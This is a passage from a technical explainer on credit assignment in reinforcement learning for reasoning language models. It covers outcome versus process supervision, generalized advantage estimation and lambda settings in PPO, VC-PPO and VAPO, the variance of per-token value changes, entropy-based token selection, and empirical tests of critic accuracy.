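If values computed from final rewards are the right quantity for judging steps, separate feedback on each step might seem unnecessary. Jia and colleagues compare the two kinds of supervision for a fixed collection of responses. Under process supervision the data include the reward of every step, and under outcome supervision they include only the total. Their method for outcome supervision fits a reward to each step so that the fitted rewards add up to the observed totals, then trains on the fitted rewards as if they were real. The extra loss is at most of the order of

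$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of responses, *N* the number of candidate reward functions and δ the allowed probability that the bound fails. *C* measures how well the data cover the policies that training might produce. It is the largest ratio between how often such a policy takes an action in a state and how often the data do. Earlier analyses needed the same kind of ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than process supervision.

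This is of limited help with text. Jia and colleagues point out that when the state is the whole prefix, the last state contains the entire response, so the ratio for single states becomes a ratio for whole trajectories again. If a new policy makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more probable, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more probable.

The result also assumes that someone has already collected the data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that must collect their own data by exploring. In one two-step task, the reward depends on *d* unknown numbers. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as *d*² for a learner given each step's reward, but exponentially in *d* for one given only the total. For tasks with deterministic transitions, the paper also bases a learning method on the cancellation. The method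 uses differences between value estimates as step rewards and adjusts the estimates until these differences add up to the observed outcome.

Neither comparison shows a benefit from step rewards when the checker rewards only the final answer. In that case every earlier step has a true reward of zero, so the total reward equals the reward of the last step. Human labels for sound steps add information because they include a judgement about the reasoning that the final answer does not provide.

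## How a critic's estimates become a score for each token

If a critic gave exact values, the training program could score each token by the change in value alone. But a trained critic gives only estimates, which can be wrong at any token. The final reward records whether the response succeeded, but it doesn't distinguish one token from another. PPO combines the critic's estimates with the final reward through generalized advantage estimation. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) developed this method in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* to teach simulated robots to walk and stand up. A single setting, lambda, controls how much the scores rely on the critic.

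### The one-step error and the weighted sum

The calculation starts with how far the critic's estimate moves when the policy writes a token. Let $\hat V(s_t)$ be the estimate just before the token at position *t*. The *one-step error* is

$$\delta_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

At the last token, the reward *R* replaces the next estimate. The difference counts as an error in the earlier estimate because the later one takes one more token into account.

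A token's score is the sum of its own one-step error and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor of lambda at each position:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots + \lambda^{T-1-t}\,\delta_{T-1}$$

A program can compute the scores backwards from the end of the response. The last token's score is its own error, and each earlier token's score is its own error plus lambda times the next token's score.

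When λ is 0, only the token's own error remains, so the score is the critic's estimated value change. When λ is 1, all the errors have full weight, and the intermediate estimates cancel in the sum. This leaves $R - \hat V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the critic's estimate before the token, so the critic serves only as a baseline. Between these settings, the score mostly reflects how the estimate changes over roughly the next 1/(1 − λ) tokens, which is 20 tokens at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99.

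The response about the last two digits of 7¹⁰² shows how much the setting matters. The table treats each step as one action and assumes the critic's estimates are exact.

| Step | Lambda 0 | Lambda 0.5 | Lambda 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | +0.02 | +0.15 | +0.60 |
| Key idea | +0.43 | +0.27 | +0.58 |
| Slip | −0.75 | −0.33 | +0.15 |
| Slip caught | +0.80 | +0.85 | +0.90 |
| Answer | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

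At lambda 1, every score is positive because the response succeeded. The slip gets 1 − 0.85 = +0.15, so training on this response makes the policy slightly more likely to repeat a mistake that cut the chance of success from 85% to 10%.

### Why the average update is still right

After this slip, the policy succeeds 10% of the time. The slip scores 1 − 0.85 = +0.15 in the responses that succeed and 0 − 0.85 = −0.85 in the 90% that fail. Its average score is therefore 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.9 × (−0.85) = −0.75, which equals the change in value. The key idea scores +0.58 in the 85% of responses that go on to succeed and −0.42 in the rest, and its average of +0.43 also equals its change in value.

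The same holds for every token, because the final reward on average equals the token's action value. Lambda 0 and lambda 1 therefore give the same average update when the critic is exact.

Scores are much noisier at lambda 1 than at lambda 0. The set-up raises the value by only 0.02, but at lambda 1 its score is either +0.60 or −0.40, depending on how the rest of the response turns out. The program would need about 600 responses with this set-up before the average score was as large as its standard error. With an exact critic and lambda 0, a single response would give a score of exactly 0.02.

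Longer responses can make the update noisier. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) show that when the only reward is a final one between 0 and 1, the variance of the update grows at most in proportion to the number of actions. That is an upper limit, but the noise did rise with length in their measurements on simulated control tasks.

### What happens when the critic is wrong

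Suppose the critic's estimate stays at 0.85 after the slip, when the true value has dropped to 0.10. At lambda 0, the slip scores 0.85 − 0.85 = 0 in every response that contains it, so the policy gets no signal to avoid it. Catching the slip scores only +0.05 instead of +0.80. An error like this, which sampling more responses doesn't remove, is called a *bias*.

At lambda 1, the only estimate that affects the slip's score is the one before it, which is still correct, so the score still averages −0.75. The mistaken estimate of 0.85 affects the next step's score instead. Suppose the policy catches the slip at that step one time in nine and then succeeds 90% of the time, and always fails when it misses the slip. With the correct estimate of 0.10, the score averages +0.80 when the policy catches the slip and −0.10 when it misses it. With the mistaken estimate, both averages are 0.75 lower, at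 +0.05 and −0.85, so the gap between them is still 0.90. Because this shift is the same whatever the policy writes next, it doesn't change the average update, as with any other baseline. It does add noise, raising the average squared score at this step from 0.09 to 0.65.

Schulman and colleagues prove the general result that at lambda 1 the average update is correct regardless of the critic's accuracy. Below 1, an inaccurate critic can bias it. The guarantee at lambda 1 assumes that the program scores a response before training the critic on it. If the program trains the critic first, then in the extreme case the paper describes, the critic fits the sampled responses so closely that every one-step error is zero and the policy has nothing to learn from.

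A lambda between 0 and 1 can still penalize a mistaken token when the critic's estimate drops a little late. If the drop is 0.75 and comes 100 tokens after the mistake, it adds −0.27 to the mistaken token's score when lambda is 0.99, but only −0.004 when lambda is 0.95.

Wei and colleagues measured both bias and noise on two control tasks, where about two million trajectories gave them a close approximation of the true policy gradient. They describe each method by two numbers. The *alignment* *c* is the cosine of the angle between the method's average update and the true gradient, so it is 1 when the directions match. The *noise scale* *ν* is the variance of the update from one trajectory divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of *B* trajectories, the expected cosine is approximately

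$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the noise term but can't raise the cosine above *c*. In an invented example, a method that relies heavily on the critic has *c* = 0.7 and *ν* = 100, and one that doesn't has *c* = 0.9 and *ν* = 1,000. With 100 trajectories per update, the cosine is 0.49 for the first method and 0.27 for the second. With 10,000, the values are 0.70 and 0.86.

The measurements on the harder task, a simulated running robot, mostly followed this pattern. Every version of PPO had lower alignment than the critic-free GRPO, and PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. The version that relied most on the critic lost more alignment as training went on. But these experiments used small networks on control tasks, and Wei and colleagues did not measure gradients for language models.

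### The final reward fades over long responses

Schulman and colleagues usually got their best results on simulated robots with lambda between 0.9 and 0.99. Their robots earned some reward at every time step, so even a 20-step window contained plenty of information about success. Developers of language models adopted 0.95 as a default, but a reasoning model gets its only reward at the end of its response.

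*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) points out that a distant reward barely affects a token's score when lambda is 0.95. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) A reward 100 tokens away has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³. For nearly all tokens in a long response, the score therefore depends almost entirely on how the critic's estimates change over the next few dozen tokens.

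The same fading can also make the critic less accurate. With lambda set to 1, the critic is trained to predict the final reward at every position. Many PPO programs instead use the policy's lambda for the critic too, and set the critic's target at each token to its current estimate plus the token's score. If that lambda is 0.95, the target for an early prefix comes almost entirely from the critic's own later estimates, and the final reward has little effect on it.

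A critic can predict such targets well without learning much about success. For example, when Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) used a lambda of 0.99 in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, their critic soon explained nearly all the variation in its targets, but the policy's training remained unstable. When they switched the critic's target to the final reward, training became more stable and faster.

Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance proposed a method called VC-PPO, which uses a lambda of 1 for the critic's targets and a lower lambda for the policy's scores. They argue that noisy targets do less harm to a critic fitted by squared error than noisy scores do to policy updates.

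Their other remedy is to pretrain the critic. Developers often initialized it from a reward model, a network trained to score finished responses. Such a network tends to give unfinished text low scores, so its estimates climb as a response gets longer, even when the reasoning makes no progress. This makes the one-step errors too high, and Yuan and colleagues found that early tokens got the largest undeserved scores. The policy's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. VC-PPO therefore holds the policy fixed at first, samples responses from it, and trains the critic on their final rewards before the policy starts to learn. With this pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

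Yuan and colleagues tested the method on a 32-billion-parameter model with AIME problems. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. They also varied the policy's lambda while keeping the critic's at 1:

| Policy's lambda | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

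At lambda 0.95, the final reward had practically no direct influence on most tokens, yet the policy learned more than it did at lambda 1. The pretrained critic's local estimates must therefore have contained some useful information. The comparison doesn't show that they were accurate, since a biased signal with little noise can work better than an unbiased but noisy one when training is short.

Yuan and colleagues also claim that any value function can be used in this calculation without biasing the policy update, but this is true only when lambda is 1. Their derivation removes the estimate before the token, which is a valid baseline, but leaves the estimates after it in the formula. Those later estimates depend on what the policy wrote, so their errors don't cancel.

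Pretraining the critic seems to matter less in some later work. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from it when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that the model could already solve, though they did use a short warm-up in larger experiments. But *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced a critic-based method without its pretrained critic and found that it lagged well behind GRPO early in training. *Li²SAO* therefore uses GRPO-style group scores until the critic has learned enough.

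### How VAPO adapts lambda to length

A fixed lambda treats short and long responses very differently. At 0.99, the first token's weight on the final reward is 0.37 in a response of 100 tokens and about 10⁻⁴⁴ in one of 10,000. *VAPO*, which followed VC-PPO a month later, keeps the pretrained critic and the separate lambdas but sets the policy's lambda according to the response's length *l*:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}$$

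The window 1/(1 − λ) then equals α*l*, a fixed fraction of the response length. VAPO uses α = 0.05, so λ is 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.99875 for a 16,000-token response.

Lambda gets closer to 1 as responses get longer, but the reward also gets further from the first token. The two effects nearly cancel:

$$\lambda^{\,l-1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}\right)^{l-1} \to\; e^{-1/\alpha}$$

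With α = 0.05 the limit is e⁻²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The final reward's weight in the first token's score is close to this whether the response has 1,000 tokens or 16,000. In the longer response, the final reward has at least half its full weight only for about the last 550 tokens, and more than 1% of it only for the last 3,700. The scores of earlier tokens come almost entirely from how the critic's estimates change over the next several hundred tokens.

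This changes how Shao and Cheng's criticism applies to VAPO. They observe that lambda approaches 1 for very long responses and infer that the policy's scores approach the Monte Carlo form, the final reward minus the critic's estimate. But they don't give α a value or calculate how much weight the final reward has in the score of a token thousands of positions earlier. At VAPO's setting, the scores of early tokens are far from the Monte Carlo form. This also strengthens their argument that adjusting lambda can't compensate for a poor critic. If VAPO's critic misjudges an early step and its later estimates don't correct the error within the window, the final reward has too little weight to correct that step's score.

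VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, a record for its base model in April 2025. The ByteDance team removed each of its seven changes in turn. The score fell to 11 without critic pretraining, to 33 without separate lambdas, and to 45 without the adaptive lambda. The run without the adaptive lambda presumably used VC-PPO's fixed lambda of 0.95. If so, the adaptive lambda's 15-point gain can't have come from the first tokens receiving more of the final reward, because their weight is negligible under both settings. The wider window and the stronger signal near the end of each response are more likely causes.

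Later tests were less favourable. In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO at lambda 1 with a version of VAPO that combined the adaptive lambda with changed clipping and extra training on correct responses. On seven mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 34.6% with PPO and 32.0% with VAPO, while an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 37.5% with PPO and 37.6% with VAPO.

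### Lambda in recent training recipes

Training recipes from the second half of 2026 give the final reward far more weight than VAPO did. Wang and colleagues use lambda 1 in their main experiments. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) of Mistral AI also use lambda 1, for both the critic and the policy. They advise against lower values for language models in general because of the bias.

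Qi and colleagues keep VAPO's formula but set α to 0.4, which gives the first token a weight of about 0.08. They chose this adaptive lambda after comparing it with fixed values of 0.99 and 1 on their small set of solvable problems. With lambda fixed at 0.99, the model fitted the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on the 2025 AIME declined after an early peak. A lambda of 1 avoided the decline, but the model learned more slowly. The adaptive setting fell between the two. Training with the fixed 0.99 had been unstable until they improved the critic, partly by restricting its estimates to between 0 and 1. According to Qi and colleagues, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adapts lambda to length. That method samples one response per prompt and updates the critic more often than the policy.

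The following table gives the first token's weight on the final reward in a response of 10,000 tokens.

| Recipe | Policy's lambda | First token's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Older PPO default | 0.95 | about 10⁻²²³ |
| VAPO | adaptive, α = 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Qi and colleagues | adaptive, α = 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Venkatraman and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | 1 | 1 |

Wei and colleagues compared several values of α using a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With α = 0.1, which gives the first token a weight of 0.00005, PPO fell behind GRPO once each update used 1,024 responses or more. With α at 0.5 or 1.5, which give the first token weights of 0.14 and 0.51, PPO and GRPO performed equally well by the end. On the control tasks, λ = 1 and α = 1.5 gave almost identical scores at every batch size. Heavy reliance on the critic seems to help mainly when responses are scarce, as the formula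 for alignment and noise predicts.

A high lambda protects the policy from the critic's local errors by making less use of its local estimates. At lambda 1, the critic still makes scores differ within a response. The slip scores +0.15 and catching it scores +0.90, and the difference of 0.75 is exactly the estimated value change. But replacing the critic with a constant would leave the average update the same. The policy learns that the slip was a mistake because responses containing it usually fail, and the critic can only reduce the number of responses needed to learn this.

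With a low lambda, the policy could learn about a step from a single response, provided the critic's estimate moves in the right direction at that step. Ordinary critics' estimates often don't, but with a better critic, Wang and colleagues trained a policy successfully even at lambda 0, applied to whole segments of text.

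## How much a single token or step changes the chance of success

Shao and Cheng's second premise is that values differ too little from one token to the next to guide a policy. But the earlier figure of 0.00003 per token for a 16,000-token response is a net change, in which rises and falls cancel. In the response about 7¹⁰², for example, the slip and its correction nearly cancel. Squaring the changes before adding them prevents this, and the expected sum of the squares has a simple exact formula.

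### The squared changes have a fixed average total

Under a fixed policy, the value before a token is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, so the expected change at every token is zero. The value still rises over successful responses and falls over failed ones.

Let $d_t$ be the change at position *t*, and *p* the value of the bare prompt. When the policy reaches a later position, any earlier change is already a fixed number, while the later change still averages zero. The product of the two therefore also averages zero. Squaring the sum of all the changes gives the individual squares plus products of this kind, and the products vanish on average. The sum itself is *R* − *p*, so

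$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t d_t^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-p)^2\big] = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves this for tokens, and *BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves it for any division of a response into steps. The formula requires a reward of 0 or 1, no discounting, and responses sampled from the same policy that defines the values. If a different model wrote the text, the values could drift up or down.

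For a problem that the policy solves half the time, the expected squared changes in the chance of success add up to 0.25. Spread evenly over 10,000 tokens, this total gives a mean squared change of 0.000025 per token, or a root-mean-square change of 0.005. Spread over 50 steps instead, it gives a root-mean-square change of about 0.07 per step. For the 16,000-token response, the root-mean-square change would be 0.004 per token, more than 100 times the net change per token.

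Changes of this size are still hard to measure by sampling. An estimate from *K* continuations of a prefix with value *v* has variance *v*(1 − *v*)/*K*. Measuring a change takes two such estimates, so the variance of the difference is about 0.5/*K* when the values are near 0.5. With *N* decisions, the mean squared change is 0.25/*N*, so the noise is as large as the typical change when *K* = 2*N*.

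| Decisions in the response | Typical change | Continuations per prefix |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005 | 20,000 |
| 150 sentences | 0.04 | 300 |
| 50 steps | 0.07 | 100 |
| 10 long segments | 0.16 | 20 |

For a single response, measuring every token in the first row would take 200 million continuations, while measuring all the steps in the third row would take 5,000. Even with that many, the noise would be as large as the typical change, and reducing the noise to one third of that size would take nine times as many continuations. These figures assume that the two prefixes get separate continuations and that every decision has the same typical effect.

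The total is smaller for problems that the policy nearly always or almost never solves. It is 0.09 at a success rate of 0.9 and about 0.001 at a success rate of one in a thousand. In the second case, the typical change per token over 10,000 tokens is 0.0003. Shao and Cheng's premise is therefore strongest for very hard problems.

### A few decisions can carry most of the total

The formula fixes the average total but not how it is divided among the tokens. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two approaches, one that always works and one that never does. That choice raises or lowers the value by 0.5. The square of this change is 0.25, which is the whole total, so no other token changes the value.

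The formula also limits the number of large changes. Each change of at least *x* contributes at least *x*² to the sum, so a response contains on average at most *p*(1 − *p*)/*x*² of them. For *p* = 0.5, that is an average of at most one change of 0.5 or more, four of 0.25 or more, and 25 of 0.1 or more. Nearly all tokens in a 10,000-token response must therefore have small effects. The few large changes are much easier to measure. With 128 continuations at each prefix, the noise is at most about 0.06, a quarter of a change of 0.25.

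The total for an individual response can differ widely from the average. The problem about 7¹⁰² has a starting value of 0.40 and so an average total of 0.24. In the response with the slip, the squared changes add up to 1.40, because the value falls a long way and then recovers. If the value had gone directly from 0.85 to 0.90, the total would have been 0.20.

Measurements of real responses also show that steps have uneven effects. Kazemnejad and colleagues plotted the value changes of individual steps on a subset of MATH and found that most were close to zero. Some of these steps may come from problems that the model almost always or almost never solves, where the chance of success usually changes little over the whole response. Sampling noise also hides small effects. Even with 256 continuations per prefix, the number the study used to test critics, the noise in the difference between two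 value estimates can reach 0.04.

A step can be necessary for the right answer and still barely change the value. If a policy has chosen a sound method and almost always carries it out correctly, the value after that choice already accounts for the likely success of the calculation, so doing the calculation correctly raises the value only slightly.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten MATH problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They compared the final answers of the two sets, counting only replacements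 that differed in meaning from the original sentence.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked on earlier work, changed the answers more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. But when the model was interrupted after each sentence and made to answer at once, calculations had the largest effect, because an interrupted model can't use a calculation that it would almost certainly have done later.

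One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, overlooking that the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Its sampled success rate fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where it began converting the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer at that point showed no such jump, because it did not yet have the correct answer of 19.

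These measurements are good at finding large effects but not small ones. With 100 continuations, the noise in a difference in success rates can reach 0.07, while an even split over 144 sentences would give a typical change of only 0.04. The importance score also isn't quite a value change, because it counts shifts between two wrong answers and compares a sentence with different alternatives instead of with the policy's average choice. Ten problems are too few to establish how common such decisive sentences are.

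Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, also separate planning from execution, but by wording. They collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. Tokens in these phrases, such as "let's try a different approach", count as planning, and all others count as execution.

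During reinforcement learning, the models quickly became more confident in their execution tokens. Later gains in accuracy came with more varied planning phrases and longer responses. This is plausibly because calculation errors decide many outcomes early in training, and the choice of method matters more once the model calculates reliably. But the evidence is only correlational, since the study tracked confidence and variety of wording, not how much each token changed the chance of success. In some stronger models, the early phase of rising confidence was short or absent.

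### Uncertain tokens are not always decisive

Finding decisive tokens by sampling is expensive, so some researchers look for tokens where the policy is unsure what to write. They measure this with *entropy*, which for next-token probabilities $\pi_k$ is

$$H = -\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$$

The entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, computed it for more than a million tokens that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01. In a choice between two tokens, an entropy of 0.01 means that one has a probability of about 99.9%. Another 20% of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672, roughly that of a 60–40 choice. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" had high average entropy, while word endings and parts of formulas had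 low entropy.

The same team then trained models on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME by 11 points and made little difference for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on the other 80% of tokens made results markedly worse. This suggests that high-entropy tokens are useful for training, but entropy measures only the spread of the policy's choices, not whether those choices lead to different outcomes.

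Zhao and colleagues separate these two factors. They write the expected squared value change at a position as

$$\nu = C\,\kappa$$

where *C* is the probability that two independent draws of the next token differ, and κ is half the average squared difference in value when they do. Entropy is closely related to *C* but contains no information about κ. In their counterexample, a response consists of two tokens, each a fair coin toss, and the reward depends only on the second. Both tokens have the same entropy, but the first has no effect on success and the second has an expected squared change of 0.25.

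Low entropy is more informative, because ν cannot exceed half the entropy. But this limits only the average effect at a position, and a rare token there can still greatly reduce the chance of success. Suppose a policy writes the correct exponent in the factorization of 360 with probability 0.999. The entropy is about 0.008 and the expected squared change is only 0.0006, but the value falls by 0.80 in the one response in a thousand with the wrong exponent.

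To measure both factors, Zhao and colleagues sampled about 13,000 token positions from 800 responses by Qwen3-8B-Base, half of them correct. At each position they tried several next tokens and generated 48 continuations after each, 3.58 million in total. The 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each response accounted for 62% of the expected squared change in the chance of success in correct responses and 82% in wrong ones. A separate measurement, with four possible tokens per position and eight continuations after each, gave 68% for correct responses and 63% for wrong ones.

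Entropy therefore helps locate decisive tokens, mainly because the policy's choices vary more at uncertain positions. The difference in outcome between alternatives was about the same across most of the entropy ranking, though the estimates for confident tokens were noisy. The exception was the top 0.25%, about two tokens per response, where κ was about six times as large as at positions ranked between 2.5% and 20%. The absolute sizes are less reliable than the shares, since the estimated totals in the four-token measurement were 2.4 and 3.0 times *p*(1 − *p*).

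A training experiment by Zhao and colleagues also supports using entropy as a rough guide. When they gave more weight to tokens with high entropy, the model scored 33.8% on the 2024 AIME. It scored 25.5% when they shuffled the entropy ranking at random and 17.6% when they reversed it. Each figure comes from a single training run and a test of only 30 problems.

Entropy is least useful once the outcome is nearly settled. Yang and colleagues point out that entropy can be high when a model is phrasing a redundant check, such as "Wait, should I re-check", even though it is almost certain to answer correctly. The expected squared change in value at a prefix with value *V* can't exceed *V*(1 − *V*), so it is at most 0.01 when *V* is 0.99, however high the entropy. Their training method generates extra continuations from selected points in a response. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 46.6% on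 five benchmarks when those points were chosen by entropy, and 48.1% when they were chosen where the sampled outcomes were most mixed. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks in the reasoning or only the model's uncertainty.

### Whether early steps matter less

Shao and Cheng expect the signal to be weakest for early steps, because they are furthest from the outcome. Discounting would have this effect: with a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 10,000 tokens away would count for about 0.00005 of its value. Without discounting, the formula for the squared changes does not depend on position. In the example with two coin tosses, all the effect comes from the last token, but it would come from the first if the reward depended on the first toss instead.

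If anything, less change in the chance of success remains for later steps, on average. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), a paper on training models that control robots, proves that the expected sum of squared future changes in value, starting from a prefix with value *v*, is *v*(1 − *v*). This expected sum is 0.25 at the start of a problem with even odds and about 0.05 once the value reaches 0.95. It can rise again within a response, for example if a mistake takes the value from 0.95 back to 0.50, but its average over all responses can only fall, because every change uses up part of the total.

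The same factor appears in the log-odds form. *OPPO* (2026) shows that a small shift in log-odds changes the value by approximately *V*(1 − *V*) times the shift. The same shift therefore changes the value about five times as much when *V* is 0.50 as when it is 0.95. The factor is also small when *V* is near 0, so later tokens have little effect in a response that went badly wrong early.

Measurements support this for at least some tasks. Yang and colleagues looked for the earliest point at which all the sampled continuations were correct and the estimated value was reliably above 0.85. For a model trained with the critic-free method DAPO, responses to 500 MATH problems averaged 3,380 tokens, of which 1,270 came after that point. In the response to the problem about binary digits, the decisive sentence also came early, as the 13th of more than 60.

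The effects of early steps are still harder to estimate in practice, even when those effects are the largest in the response. Sampling from an early prefix takes more compute because the continuations are longer, and when lambda is below 1, the final reward has less weight in the scores of early tokens.

### When finer decisions make actions look alike

In 1993, in work on a method called advantage updating, Leemon Baird described how the values of different actions become harder to tell apart when an agent makes decisions more often. Suppose a robot chooses a motor command every tenth of a second, and one command leads to success 70% of the time and another 60%. If the robot chooses every thousandth of a second instead, a bad command does little harm before the next one replaces it. The two action values, which here are the chances of success, might then differ by only 0.001. As the time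 step shrinks towards zero, every action value approaches the value of the state, so the difference in value between good and bad actions also approaches zero.

Q-learning methods estimate the value of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. When a single step barely changes the outcome, the actions have nearly equal values, and small errors in the estimates can easily reverse their order. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization*, showed in experiments that standard versions get worse as time steps shrink, even though faster reactions should help. Following Baird, they learn the state value separately from the advantage and divide the advantage by the length of the time step, so that it stays large enough to learn.

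Text has the same problem of scale. A critic that estimates each prefix's value separately must detect a small difference between two much larger numbers. As with the robot, learning the change directly may help.

The limit doesn't apply to tokens, because a token is not a short slice of a longer action. After "360 = 2³ × 3", the choice between the exponents 2 and 3 changes the value by 0.80 however many tokens the rest of the response contains. The typical change also shrinks more slowly. With a time step 100 times shorter, the difference in value between the robot's actions is about 100 times smaller. Dividing a response into 100 times as many decisions makes the root-mean-square change only 10 times smaller, because the sum of the squared changes stays the same.

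Grouping tokens into steps makes changes in value much easier to measure. Steps of 200 tokens have a root-mean-square change about 14 times that of single tokens. In *TPPO*, Wang and colleagues compared values at nine points spaced a tenth of the response apart, with 128 continuations at each. For a problem with a 50% chance of success, the typical change between neighbouring points would be about 0.16, well above the noise of at most 0.06. However, changes within a step can cancel. If the slip and its correction in the response about 7¹⁰² fell into the same step, the measurement would show only a net rise of 0.05.

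## How well trained critics judge single steps

Changes in value over whole steps are often large enough to measure, so researchers can check whether a critic's estimates follow them. Shao and Cheng's third premise implies that the estimates won't, because a network that learns smooth functions will blur the sharp drop caused by a single logical error. Several groups have tested this on ordinary critics, which read a prefix once and output one number.

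### Comparing a critic with sampled outcomes

A policy can restart from any prefix when given that text as input. Researchers can therefore sample many continuations, treat their average reward as the prefix's true value, and compare the critic's estimate with it.

Tests of a critic can measure the size of its errors, whether it ranks several candidate steps correctly, or whether it gets the direction of change in value from one prefix to a later one right. A critic whose estimates were all 0.2 too high would have large errors but would still get every ranking and direction right. Ranking and direction are the better tests of step-by-step guidance because a token's advantage is a difference between values.

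| Study | Size of policy | Distance between prefixes | Continuations per prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | 1.1 and 7 billion | one step, at most about a sentence | 256 |
| Shan and colleagues | 8 billion | about 120 tokens | 16 for errors, 32 for order |
| Wang and colleagues, *TPPO* | 8 billion | a tenth of the response | 128 |
| Manvi and colleagues | 1.7 billion | nine evenly spaced prefixes | 8 |

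The reference values are noisy too. For a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.03 with 256 continuations, 0.09 with 32 and 0.18 with 8.

### Accurate overall and poor at choosing

Kazemnejad and colleagues provide the clearest case of a critic that does well on one test and badly on another. They tuned PPO extensively before testing its critic, and they checked the critic's health with a standard measure called explained variance:

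$$1 - \frac{\sum (v - \hat v)^2}{\sum (v - \bar v)^2}$$

Here *v* is the reference value of a prefix, $\hat v$ is the critic's estimate and $\bar v$ is the average reference value over all prefixes. A perfect critic scores 1, and a critic scores 0 if its estimate is $\bar v$ for every prefix. The PPO critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, so they would normally count as well trained.

The same kind of critic did much worse at choosing between steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest reference value. Random picks would be right 20% of the time. The critic stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly. Averaging just nine sampled continuations identified the best step with high accuracy throughout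 training, so the task was possible.

Both results can hold because explained variance pools prefixes from all problems. Suppose the policy's values average 0.9 on half the problems and 0.1 on the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each problem. Differences between problems then contribute 0.16 to the total variance of 0.20, and differences within problems contribute 0.04. A critic that outputs 0.9 for every prefix of an easy problem and 0.1 for every prefix of a hard one has a mean squared error of 0.04. Its explained variance is therefore 0.8, even though it gives all five candidate steps the same estimate.

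The real critic was probably not this extreme, and it may have followed some large changes within responses. But the ranking test removes everything the candidates share, including the problem's difficulty, and little useful signal remained. The critic's absolute estimates were also often wrong. The share within 0.05 of the reference value started low and rose to about 65%, and the critic often gave high estimates to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded.

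### Ranking candidates and predicting direction

Shan and colleagues ran a similar ranking test on 1,024 problems with longer candidate steps. They report how often an ordinary critic gave its highest estimate to the best candidate:

| Candidates | Critic | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 50% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 25% |
| 8 | 20.4% | 12.5% |

This critic did only slightly better than chance. Noise in the reference values makes it look somewhat worse than it was. If two candidates have true values of 0.50 and 0.55, averages of 32 continuations put them in the right order only about 66% of the time, so even an exact critic would appear to score about 66%. Noise can't account for the whole shortfall, because a critic that reasons in text before giving its estimate reached 71% with two candidates.

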